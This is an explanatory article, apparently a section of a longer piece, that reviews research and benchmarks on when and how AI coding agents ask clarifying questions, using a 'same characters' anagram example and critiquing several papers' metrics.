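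### Looking for the answer before asking

A model can remove some uncertainty by reading the surrounding project. If `same_chars` belongs to a file called `anagram_game.py`, or an existing test compares "loop" with "plop", the chance of misreading the request may drop from 20% to 1% or 2% without the user having to do anything.

In larger tasks, coding agents can often infer missing requirements from the project. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

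Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. In an example from the paper, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the shop's owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally would charge customers twice. If it asked the owner "Should I retry after a timeout?", the owner would confidently say yes, and customers would still be charged twice.

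Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from code, records or experiments. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks and never more than two. The success rates of eight leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with this instruction than with the full specification. The agents often did not open the record that would have clarified a missing requirement, or did not use evidence that their own test runs had printed. The tasks are artificial, because a language model created the gaps in the instructions and placed the clues, but they show that agents that are allowed to ask questions still need to check the available evidence.

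### What developers publish

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version has a guideline headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The version of October 27, 2025 applies the idea to agents (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid mistakes such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", it says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

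OpenAI revised the document again on August 18, 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance for older models and a new section on capabilities and limits. None is about clarifying questions, although the notes also mention small, unspecified changes.

"When appropriate" lets the model choose the threshold, so this guidance is compatible with almost any value of p. But its order suits our example, where stating an assumption is usually less trouble than asking a question.

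*How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a summary of Anthropic's research by the software vendor Darwin AI, reports that Anthropic trains Claude to recognize its own uncertainty and ask for help, and encourages other developers to do the same. This is a training aim and, like OpenAI's wording, doesn't specify how uncertain a model must be before it asks.

### Software issues with missing details

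In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separated three skills that an agent needs to handle ambiguous requests: noticing that something is missing, asking for it and using the answer. They took 500 issues (bug reports or feature requests) from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark built from real Python projects on GitHub. Human annotators had already judged these issues clear enough to solve. GPT-4o then wrote a short version of each that kept the topic but left out the details.

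Six models used the agent platform OpenHands to work on the issues under three conditions. They received either the full issue, the short version with no chance to ask questions, or the short version with a simulated user to ask. GPT-4o played the user. It was given the full issue and replied "I don't have that information" when the issue contained no answer. In the third condition, the instructions required the models to ask questions, because they hardly ever did otherwise.

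Every model solved significantly more issues when it could ask questions than when it couldn't, by up to 74%, but significantly fewer than with the full text. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues with the short version and answers to its questions as with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Haiku is much weaker at coding than Sonnet 3.5, so the ability to use answers doesn't depend only on coding ability.

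In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model either a full or a shortened issue at random and let it decide whether to ask questions. They tried three instructions, ranging from neutral (ask if anything is unclear) to strong (success depends on asking). Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the strong instruction, which reduced how often it failed to ask about a shortened issue from 44% to 18%. Sonnet 3.5 did best with moderate encouragement. DeepSeek-v2 asked less as the encouragement grew, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all.

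Vijayvargiya and colleagues rank the results by accuracy, which treats a needless question and a missed gap as equally bad. Under the cost rule they are not. Suppose a missed gap costs 10 minutes and each issue on which the agent asks costs 1. If u is the share of unclear issues, m the share of those on which the agent asks nothing and f the share of clear issues on which it asks, the average cost per issue is

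u × (10m + (1 − m)) + (1 − u) × f

| Model and instruction | Asks needlessly (f) | Misses a gap (m) | Cost if half are unclear | Cost if 1 in 20 is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 3% | 18% | 1.33 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 24% | 9% | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 93% | 6% | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| An agent that always asks | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

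If half of all issues are unclear, an agent that always asks incurs a lower total penalty than Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model in the experiment. If only one in twenty is unclear, Sonnet 4 has by far the lowest penalty, and even Qwen, which doesn't ask, incurs half the penalty of always asking. How much an agent should ask therefore depends on how often users' requests are unclear, a share that the benchmark fixes by design. The calculation also makes Llama look better than it should, because it assumes that every question obtains the missing information, while Llama asked few questions and they were vague.

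An agent doesn't always use the answers it gets. Some models asked the simulated user which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues when it had this information and 38% when it didn't. Qwen 3 Coder solved 52% with it and 55% without. In the logs, Qwen received the file names, searched the project again anyway and found the same files. The Sonnet models explored the code before asking, and asked about four questions per issue, while Qwen asked six.

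The experiment probably makes missing information easier to notice than it is in practice. Unclear issues written by people contain more error messages and code than GPT-4o's summaries, so they look more like complete issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. Memorization is another concern, and Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-Bench Verified because leading models have memorized many of its problems.

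### Agents that must decide for themselves

Trinh and colleagues tested newer models on 300 tasks, half of them changes to large software projects and half database queries. Human annotators had removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. An agent could ask for them at any time, but got a useful reply only if its question targeted one of the gaps. The figures are the shares of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts:

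| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, may ask | Software, full information | Software, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent has to close every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four only 13% of the time. The drop also reflects how Trinh and colleagues selected tasks. They kept only gaps that an agent couldn't fill by searching or by a lucky guess, and only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. "Same characters" would not have qualified, since a guess between two readings is often right. The results therefore show how agents behave when they have to ask to succeed. Agents still mostly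 failed to ask, even though this is the easiest case for the cost rule.

To discourage indiscriminate questions, the benchmark has a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with fifty questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, and its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%. The formula weights precision and recall equally for every task. By the cost rule, recall should count for more when a mistake would have worse consequences.

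### Long jobs and the timing of questions

In a job that takes hours, a wrong assumption can waste more time, but so can a question, because the user may be away. Suppose an agent works for six hours and a misreading at the start wastes all of it. If the agent waits an hour for a reply and the user spends a minute on the question, asking takes about 61 minutes and saves time on average only if the chance of error is above 17% (61/360). If the agent can work on other parts until the answer comes, asking takes only the user's minute and saves time above 0.3% (1/360). An agent on a long job should therefore send its questions early and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answers.

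Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They gave agents 84 tasks with one piece of information missing and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. Their model of the decline is

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

where VOI(t) is the value of the information at time t and C(t) is the share of the agent's steps so far that depend on it. An agent that has built everything on a wrong idea of the goal has little left to save. These are the success rates (at least one success in three attempts) on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks with software tools:

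| When the information arrives | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An answer about the goal lost about three-quarters of its benefit when it came 30% of the way through the task instead of 10%. Late answers about the goal gave practically the same results as no answer, and on code-repair tasks, supplying a missing rule or limit still helped at 90% (0.68 against 0.56 without it). Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none is therefore too strong. Some of these averages rest on very few tasks.

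Agents that decided for themselves when to ask did so later than this. In 100 sessions per model on simulated office tasks with something missing, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much. That is hard to accept because every task lacked some information, even if a few were solvable without it.

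The most recent evidence comes from much larger projects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request, inspects the files, questions a simulated client for as long as it likes and then builds the software without further help. It passes only if the software passes every test. GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 100 tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 63 and the weakest of the nine models passed 39. For two of the cheaper models, Li and colleagues also varied the access to the client:

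| Access to the client's requirements | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions at any time, mixed with coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions made a far greater difference here than in the short programming problems of earlier sections. Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could ask at any time, even though they could still have asked everything at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that agents confuse old assumptions with new answers when they revise code between questions. An agent that can always ask later may also put off its questions and build on guesses.

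A model that asks questions before coding can still explore the files or data first. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of the database tasks, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. The agents in SWE-Clar also inspected their files between questions, but they still stopped asking early. Their instructions required them to clarify important details, with no limit on questions. Yet when the agents declared themselves ready, the client had fully explained on average only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model.

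### Actions outside the editor

Stating an assumption works well when the user can correct the code before it does any harm. If an agent acts on its reading immediately, the user loses that chance. Suppose someone asks an agent to go through a word list and delete every entry that has the same characters as an earlier one. Under the letter-set reading, the agent deletes "plop" because "loop" is already there. A note afterwards explains the deletion but doesn't undo it, so w is as large as W and stating the assumption doesn't reduce the harm. The agent should ask before it deletes anything, or make errors easy to correct, for instance by working on a copy or by first listing the entries it would remove.

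Agents outside programming don't seem to ask more readily. *AmbiBench* (2026), which shares only its name with Tamkin and colleagues' set of sentence-labelling tasks, tests agents that operate mobile phones. It reports that most of them follow the norms of dialogue when they start an exchange, but that they start too few. One version of Qwen-3-VL scored 2.4% on the paper's measure of whether agents seek enough information.

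### How often agents stop in everyday use

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, usage data published by Anthropic show that Claude Code stops to ask during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. In a summary of the same research, the software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

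Most of these stops had little to do with ambiguous wording. Darwin AI lists the most common reasons as offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). If those shares also hold for the most complex goals, Claude stopped to clarify a vague request in about 2% of turns on those goals. The figures don't show how often it should have stopped, since nobody compared the choices it made without asking with what users wanted. The interruptions suggest that it sometimes should have, since the most common reason for them (32%) was to supply technical context that Claude lacked.

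## Asking a question that separates the readings

A clarifying question helps only if its answer depends on which reading the user has in mind. "Should repeated letters count?" separates the readings of "check if two words have the same characters", because someone who wants an anagram checker would say yes and someone who wants to compare sets of letters would say no. "Which Python version do you use?" doesn't separate them, because the answer doesn't depend on whether repeated letters count, and `sorted` and `set` work the same way in every current version.

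A question can also be about the right words and still fail to separate the readings. A user with either reading would say yes to "Do you mean exactly the same characters?" Before sending a question, a model can work out how the user would answer under each reading. If the answers are the same, the question won't help it choose between the readings.

The question itself can also be misread. A user who wants to compare letter sets might say yes to "Should repeated letters count?", meaning that words with repeated letters can still match. "Must each letter occur the same number of times in both words?" is harder to misread. "Do you want to compare sets or multisets?" separates the readings just as well, but only for users who know the terms. Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who trained the question-writing model CLARITI, found that answerable questions refer to evidence, ask for something specific,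 are narrow in scope and lead to an answer the programmer can act on.

The question "Can you provide more details?" has none of these features. *ClarEval* lists such generic questions among the common failures of coding models, and its simulated user gives no specific answer to them. A real user might say more, but would first have to guess what the model found unclear. Yang and colleagues found that models often flag a request as ambiguous but can't identify the words responsible, which may be why they ask generic questions.

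### How ClarifyGPT finds its questions

One way to locate the problem is to compare programs instead of rereading the sentence. Mu, Shi and colleagues, in *ClarifyGPT*, a paper from 2024, describe a procedure with four stages:

1. **Generate test inputs.** The model writes a few inputs for the requested function. A conventional program then makes many more by small random changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing, repeating or replacing part of a string.
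2. **Compare programs.** The model writes 25 programs for the request, and ClarifyGPT runs them all on the test inputs. If the outputs are identical, it returns one of the programs without asking anything.
3. **Ask.** If the outputs differ, ClarifyGPT groups the programs by their outputs and picks one from each group at random. It shows these programs to the model, which has to explain what makes the request unclear and then write questions about it.
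4. **Generate again.** ClarifyGPT adds the questions and the user's answers to the end of the docstring, and the model writes a new program from the longer description.

Suppose the model supplies the words "loop" and "pool" as a test input. Functions for both readings return True. If a random change repeats an "o" in the first word, "looop" and "pool" still have the same set of letters but are no longer anagrams. Any letter-set functions among the 25 programs then disagree with the anagram functions. In the third stage, the model receives `sorted(s0) == sorted(s1)` alongside `set(s0) == set(s1)`, and the difference leads directly to a question about repeated letters.

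With the comparison, the model does not have to find the unclear words unaided, which is the hardest part of the work. If all 25 programs follow the same reading, the comparison misses the ambiguity and ClarifyGPT treats the request as clear.

### The study with ten participants

Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MBPP-sanitized, a hand-checked set of 427 short Python problems. GPT-4's programs gave different outputs on 140 of them, and it generated an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people, including students, researchers and professional developers, answered the questions. All had at least three years of Python experience, and none had worked on the paper. Each person took 42 problems, so every problem had answers from three people.

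The table gives pass@1. MBPP-ET has the same problems with about a hundred tests each, so programs that handle unusual inputs badly are more likely to fail.

| Method, all with GPT-4 | MBPP-sanitized | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|
| Code straight from the request | 70.96% | 51.52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then code | 72.68% | 53.79% |
| GPT-Engineer, which asks about every request | 73.77% | 54.96% |
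| ClarifyGPT, a language model answers | 78.69% | 58.47% |
| ClarifyGPT, people answer | 80.80% | 60.19% |

The gain of almost ten percentage points on MBPP-sanitized is large, but the participants had unit tests with the expected outputs. They hadn't written the requests, so Mu and colleagues gave them the tests to show what each program should do. Their answers could therefore pass information from the tests to the model. The study shows that a model can ask for missing information and use it, but not how well people answer questions about their own requests without correct outputs to consult.

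ClarifyGPT also relied on worked examples in its prompts. With simulated answers to its clarifying questions, it raised GPT-4's average on five benchmarks from 62.43% to 69.60% with three examples, 66.09% with one and 63.09% with none. The examples alone can't explain the gain, since the step-by-step method also used three and reached 64.25%. GPT-4 apparently needed examples of good clarifying questions. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the other model tested, are several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest.

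The participants also labelled all 427 problems, 141 of them as ambiguous and the rest as clear. The published precision and recall imply that ClarifyGPT had flagged 124 of the 141 and 16 others. That is much better detection than Richter and Papadakis's results on collapse would suggest. But the labels may not be fully independent, because the same people answered ClarifyGPT's questions. Anyone who did that before labelling knew that the system had flagged those problems.

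### Redundant questions

ClarifyGPT shows the model where its programs differ, but doesn't check whether the resulting questions are about those differences. Jia and colleagues report that the questions are often redundant, meaning they are irrelevant to the ways the model itself interprets the request. Such questions take up the user's time, and their answers make the description longer without making it clearer.

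Jia and colleagues give the example of the request to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", which DeepSeek-V3 read as intended in only 10% of its programs. They gave the request to an automated version of ClarifyGPT, in which the model answers its own questions from the sample inputs and outputs. It asked five questions, four of which didn't lead to different interpretations. The fifth, about whether one operation depends on the other, was the right question, but the model's answer was inconclusive. None of the programs written after the conversation passed.

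The case shows that questions can make matters worse, but it is weak evidence about ClarifyGPT's questions to people. A person who knew the intended result could have answered the fifth question easily. Mu and colleagues' participants also rated the questions they saw at 1.85 out of 2 for relevance, although they were rating how well the questions addressed the ambiguities, not whether each one was necessary.

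Jia and colleagues' standard for redundancy also has a drawback. If every program a model writes for "the same characters" is an anagram checker, a question about repeated letters is irrelevant to the model's own interpretations, even though it is the only question that would help a user who wants to compare letter sets.

### Expected information gain

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, score each question before asking it. Their measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants:

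EIG(q) = H(before) − Σₐ P(a) × H(after answer a)

H is entropy, the measure used earlier for clusters of programs, and P(a) is the probability that the user gives answer a. If each reading implies exactly one answer to the question, the formula reduces to the entropy of the answers:

EIG(q) = −Σₐ P(a) log₂ P(a)

A question with a predictable answer scores zero. A yes-or-no question scores at most 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely.

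Suppose the request about two words leaves two points open: whether letter counts matter, and whether "A" and "a" are different characters. Together they allow four readings. Suppose also that 70% of users want counts to matter, that 90% want capitals to matter, and that the two preferences are independent. (These percentages are invented.) Multiplying them gives the probability of each reading:

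| | Capitals matter | Capitals ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Counts matter | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Counts ignored | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The two obvious questions then have these scores:

EIG(counts) = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits
EIG(capitals) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The question about counts should come first, because the answer about capitals is already fairly predictable. Since the preferences are independent, the answer about counts doesn't change the value of asking about capitals. Together, the two answers provide 1.35 bits, which removes all the uncertainty. Asking about the Python version provides no information about which of these readings is meant.

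The measure can also give awkward questions higher scores. "Do you want an anagram check that treats capitals as different letters?" gets a yes from 63% of users and scores 0.95 bits, more than the plain question about counts, but a "no" leaves three readings open. If the model must write its program after one answer, either question raises its chance of choosing the right reading from 63% to 90%, so the extra information does not help. When questions have similar scores, the easier one to answer is better.

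#### The method and its tests

Kobalczyk and colleagues' method first has the model write a sample of possible solutions and several candidate questions. It then works out which answer each solution implies for each question, scores the questions and asks the one with the highest score. The user's answer becomes part of the request, and the process can start again.

The method gives every sampled solution the same weight because a model's preferences may not match the user's. If the sample contained one program for each of the four readings, the questions about counts and capitals would both score 1 bit, and there would be no reason to ask about counts first. However, the model's preferences can still affect the scores if programs repeat in the sample. If seven of ten sampled programs are anagram checkers and three compare letter sets, the question about counts scores 0.88 bits again.

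The main evidence for equal weights comes from a guessing game in which a model had to identify an animal by asking another model ten yes-or-no questions. At each turn, it listed twenty possible animals and wrote five candidate questions. Over 15 target animals, questions chosen with equal weights led to better guesses than questions chosen with the model's own probabilities. They also beat questions the model wrote or selected without a calculation, though by much less for GPT-4o-mini than for the older GPT-3.5. Coding requests may be different, since a model's preference for anagrams may partly reflect what most programmers want.

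A second experiment used 48 programming problems from HumanEval and APPS, with test cases as the "questions" and the benchmark's own solution supplying the answers. After four questions, models wrote more correct programs when the questions were selected by expected information gain. The benefit was again smaller for more capable models. No people took part in either experiment, and the method assumes that users answer truthfully and never say "I don't know".

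#### Readings the model never considered

A question chosen this way can separate only readings that appear in the model's sample. If the sample consists of ten anagram checkers, two of which ignore capitals, the question about counts scores zero and the question about capitals is chosen, with a score of 0.72 bits.

A more varied sample makes this less likely. In the guessing game, Kobalczyk and colleagues asked the model for a diverse and representative set of animals. With ten animals per sample, this raised the average score of 330 test questions from 0.46 to 0.57. With thirty, the average rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, because the larger sample was already varied.

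The model can also ask about purpose, even if it hasn't thought of the right reading. If it asks "What will you use the function for?", the user might mention stencils or a word game, and either answer would settle whether repeated letters matter. The method would not select this question, because a program that compares letters contains no information about why someone wants it.

### HumanEvalComm and the figure of 63%

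Expected information gain ranks questions before they are asked. To grade the questions a model has asked, researchers need requests with known gaps and a way to answer the model. In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) altered all 164 HumanEval problems by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent, incomplete or a combination of these. The work produced 762 descriptions and took two experienced engineers about 130 hours.

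Ambiguity was the hardest flaw to create because the sample calls and function headers usually revealed the intended meaning even when the sentence did not, as with the calls in HumanEval/54. Wu and Fard therefore mixed ambiguity with some incorrect information. For example, "sort the array descendingly" became "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)". The need for a question is almost obvious in such descriptions, so they are an easier test than a sentence that reads naturally under either meaning.

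Each model could reply with code or with questions. The communication rate is the share of first replies that contain no code:

communication rate = replies without code / all first replies

People often cite this benchmark for the claim that models write code without asking in over 63% of cases. Wu and Fard's own wording is "more than 60%". Subtracting the published communication rates from 100% gives these figures:

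| Model | Wrote code, all altered problems | Wrote code, ambiguous problems only | "Good question" rate, all altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 85.8% | 94.2% | 13.4% |
| CodeLlama | 89.8% | 86.4% | 37.6% |
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 95.2% | 94.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 69.2% | 74.0% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 62.1% | 60.4% | 58.7% |

"Over 63%" is slightly too high as a minimum, since DeepSeek Chat wrote code in 62.1% of its replies. It is much too low for the typical model, because the five models average about 80%. All five are small or old by current standards, and the figures can't be applied to models released in 2026.

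The last column can't be right, because CodeQwen replied without code only 4.8% of the time, yet 41.7% of its replies counted as good questions. The judge was GPT-3.5, and Wu and Fard found that it sometimes gave high marks to replies with code and an explanation but no question. GPT-3.5 also answered the models' questions. Students checked a sample of 60 replies per model and found that, for the four open models, GPT-3.5 revealed the missing information in 33% to 41% of cases where the model hadn't asked for it. Some of those models' later programs may therefore have passed because of information the models never asked for.

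Wu and Fard also tested Okanagan, a procedure in which ChatGPT writes a program, asks questions about the request and its own code, and then rewrites the program. It asked questions about 73% of the altered problems, compared with 14% for ChatGPT alone, and raised pass@1 on them from 31.3% to 39.6%. On the original problems, pass@1 fell from 65.6% to 27.5%. Okanagan often asked questions about these clear problems too, and the scoring treated a question as a failed program. A benchmark with only flawed requests would have missed this drop.

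### ClarifyCodeBench

ClarifyCodeBench, published in July 2026, replaces the general judgment of quality with a list of necessary questions, one for each detail that Fang and colleagues deleted from a task. Of its 419 tasks, 199 lack one detail, 169 lack two and 51 lack three.

Each conversation has at most six rounds, and GPT-4o plays the user. It compares the model's question with the list three times and uses the majority result. If the question matches, the model receives the deleted information. Otherwise, the model gets a standard reply that nothing is ambiguous in that respect. Fang and colleagues compared a sample of GPT-4o's decisions with human labels and found close agreement (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

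The standard reply is harder to defend. A model might ask about a real gap that the annotators overlooked, or ask a good question in words that GPT-4o doesn't recognize. The model then gets a reply that there is no problem, which is worse than no answer. Unlike this simulated user, real users also sometimes misunderstand questions or haven't decided what they want.

Fang and colleagues tested six models, one of them with and without extended reasoning:

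| Model | Questions per task | Pass@1 after its own questions | Pass@1 with complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

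A chart in the paper also shows that models scored lower when they had to write code without any clarification than when they could ask questions first, so asking helped. But they scored higher still when given all the annotated answers or the complete text, so they missed much of the possible gain when they relied on their own questions.

The size of that gap is uncertain. Every score in the last column is a multiple of 1/80 after rounding, and a single run over 419 tasks can't produce 50.0% or 35.0%. The scores for complete requirements therefore probably come from a smaller set of 80 tasks. If so, some of the difference between the last two columns may be due to one set of problems being harder than the other.

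#### Reasoning and questions

Fang and colleagues found that reasoning helps models write code more than it helps them ask questions, but the finding rests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model they ran both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its score on complete requirements rose from 48.8% to 50.0%, or one more problem if the set has 80. Its score after asking questions fell from 38.2% to 34.3%, and it asked slightly fewer questions. Replies could also be up to eight times as long with reasoning, so reasoning was not the only difference between the two modes.

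The result is reasonable evidence that reasoning didn't make this model ask more. It is hardly any evidence that reasoning improved its code.

#### Results by type of ambiguity

The models found some kinds of missing information much more easily than others. Without reasoning, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek asked for every missing detail about numerical precision and two-thirds of those about units. These gaps are easy to notice, because a program that prints a decimal number has to print it to some number of places.

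The best model asked only 12.5% of the needed questions about comparison rules, probably the category that best fits "the same characters". No model asked more than 16.7% of those about collection semantics, which also fits our phrase, and three of the five models asked none of those about the order of operations. The author of a program can compare two words or update a list without noticing that there was a choice. The percentages for the rarer types probably rest on a handful of cases each, so they support a contrast between easy and hard types but not a precise ranking.

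Fang and colleagues report a sharp drop for tasks with several gaps. Gemini asked the needed question in 27% of the tasks with one gap, and both needed questions in 8% of the tasks with two. This is about what we would expect if the model found each gap independently with probability 0.27, since it would then find both with probability 0.27² ≈ 7%.

#### Tasks that were still clear

Some of the low scores may understate how well the models did. Fang and colleagues show three failures in detail, and in two of them the shortened request still contains the necessary information.

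One task starts with a stack of 100 cards and allows at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes a card. The deleted sentence states that the stack has at least one card before each removal. A reader can work that out, since emptying the stack would take all 100 operations. The failing program started with an empty stack, which contradicts the first sentence of the request.

The other task asks for "one shortest palindrome" that begins with a given text. Fang and colleagues deleted a sample in which "ABC" becomes "ABCBA" but left the word "shortest" in the request. The failing program produced "ABCCBA". Both programs failed because the model misread clear instructions, and a careful programmer would have had no reason to ask for clarification. The two examples don't show how common such tasks are, but each one makes a model look worse for rightly asking nothing.

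### Scores for timing and number of questions

ClarifyCodeBench has two scores of its own. The Turn-discounted Key Question Rate, or TKQR, rewards a model for asking needed questions early. If n is the number of questions the model asks, K the number it needs to ask, and hᵢ is 1 when question i is a needed one it hasn't asked before and 0 otherwise, then

TKQR = [Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σᵢ₌₁^min(n, K) 1 / log₂(i + 1)]

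The numerator gives less credit to later questions, and the denominator is the best possible result for that number of questions. Suppose a model asks about the Python version first and repeated letters second, and only the second question is needed. The numerator is 1/log₂ 3 ≈ 0.63 and the denominator is 1/log₂ 2 = 1, so the model scores 0.63.

The lower sum is flawed because it stops at the number of questions the model asked. If a task needs two questions and the model asks only one of them before writing code, both sums are 1 and the model gets a perfect score. If it follows that question with one that doesn't address the missing information, its score falls to 0.61. TKQR therefore rewards a model for stopping after one good question, even if it still lacks half of the missing information.

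Optimal Round Adherence, or ORA, is meant to catch models that stop too early or go on too long:

ORA = exp(−(n − K)² / (2σ²)), with σ ≈ 0.425K

Here K is the number of needed questions plus one, because Fang and colleagues include the final turn in which the model writes code. But they define n as the number of rounds in which the model asks questions, which leaves that turn out. For a task with one needed question, the mismatch changes the scores as follows:

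| Questions asked | Formula as printed | Code turn included in both n and K | Code turn left out of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

As printed, the formula gives half marks to a model that asks only the one question it needs, and full marks to a model that also asks an unnecessary one. The published scores suggest that Fang and colleagues used a different formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning has an ORA of 0.22, but it asked only 0.29 questions per task, so the printed formula would give it at most 0.20. If both numbers included the code turn, it would score at least 0.23. A score of 0.22 is possible if both exclude that turn.

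The tasks need 1.65 questions on average. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the highest TKQR (0.30) and ORA (0.50), asked 1.54, but in tasks with a single gap, it asked the needed question only 30% of the time.

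## Showing the user an input on which the readings differ

A model can ask the user what `same_chars("aab", "abb")` should return, instead of asking whether repeated letters count. Someone who wants an anagram checker will answer False, because the first word has two a's and the second has only one, while someone who wants to compare letter sets will answer True. The user can answer without knowing what a multiset is or working out what "count" means. The model can also check its programs against the answer by running them on the same pair.

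A pair like this is a distinguishing input, an input on which two readings give different outputs. Such examples can also help people put their doubts into words. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, gave programmers a task about an "increasing contiguous subsequence". Participants who saw no examples had trouble asking what the phrase meant. One managed it only by making up a list of numbers and asking what the result would be.

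### Why the usual tests miss the difference

Both functions pass the usual checks, as they did with "cat", "act" and "dog" earlier. The words "listen" and "silent" match under both readings, and "hello" and "world" match under neither. The double l in "hello" makes no difference because the two words have different sets of letters anyway.

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,320 tests written by four language models. They found that the tests concentrate on normal inputs and leave unusual values unchecked, even for simple functions. Human-written tests tend to have the same gaps.

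Distinguishing pairs are easy to find with a small alphabet. There are eight three-letter strings over a and b, and therefore 64 ordered pairs. One string uses only a, one uses only b and six use both, so 1² + 1² + 6² = 38 pairs share a letter set. Sorted by the number of a's, the strings form groups of 1, 3, 3 and 1, so 1² + 3² + 3² + 1² = 20 pairs are anagrams. The readings disagree on the other 18 of the 38. The same count for other lengths gives:

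| Length of both strings | Ordered pairs | Same letter set | Anagrams | Readings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 64 | 38 | 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 256 | 198 | 70 | 128 |

If two words have equal length, the readings can disagree only when the words have at least three letters. One-letter words with the same letter set are identical. Two-letter words with the same letter set either repeat the same letter or contain the same two letters once each, so they are anagrams. Three-letter words can have the same letter set but repeat different letters, as "aab" and "abb" do.

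Without the condition of equal length, "a" and "aa" would be enough to show the difference between the readings. But a user who answers False for that pair may be thinking of the length of the words, not the number of a's.

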